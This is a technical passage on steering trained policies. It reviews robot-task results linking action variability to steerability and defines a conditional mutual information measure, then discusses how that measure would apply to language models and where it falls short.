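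Rho and colleagues report a similar pattern across robot tasks. In one task, the standard deviation of the starting policy's movements was only 1.1% of their average size, and strong steering reduced success to about 30%. In two other tasks, the standard deviations were 6.8% and 27.2% of the average size, and steering changed the robots' behaviour substantially while they usually still completed the task. The tasks also differed in their robots, policies and training data, so this pattern is much weaker evidence than the comparison of wide and narrow demonstrations.

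Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between steerability and a measure of how much instructions affect a policy's actions. The measure is the conditional mutual information,

I = H(action | situation) − H(action | situation, instruction),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is high when actions vary across instructions but are predictable once the instruction is known. Across different models and training datasets, its correlation with steerability was 0.74. Within one family of models, it exceeded 0.9.

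A language-model version would compare responses to the same prompt at different preference weights. With two weights requested equally often, the measure would be 1 bit if the policy gave a reckless answer for one and a timid answer for the other, and 0 if its answer didn't depend on the weight. A policy that swapped the two answers would also score 1 bit, so a high value is necessary for steerability but not sufficient. Developers would also have to calculate the measure from the trained policy, so they couldn't use it to decide whether a candidate set is worth training on.
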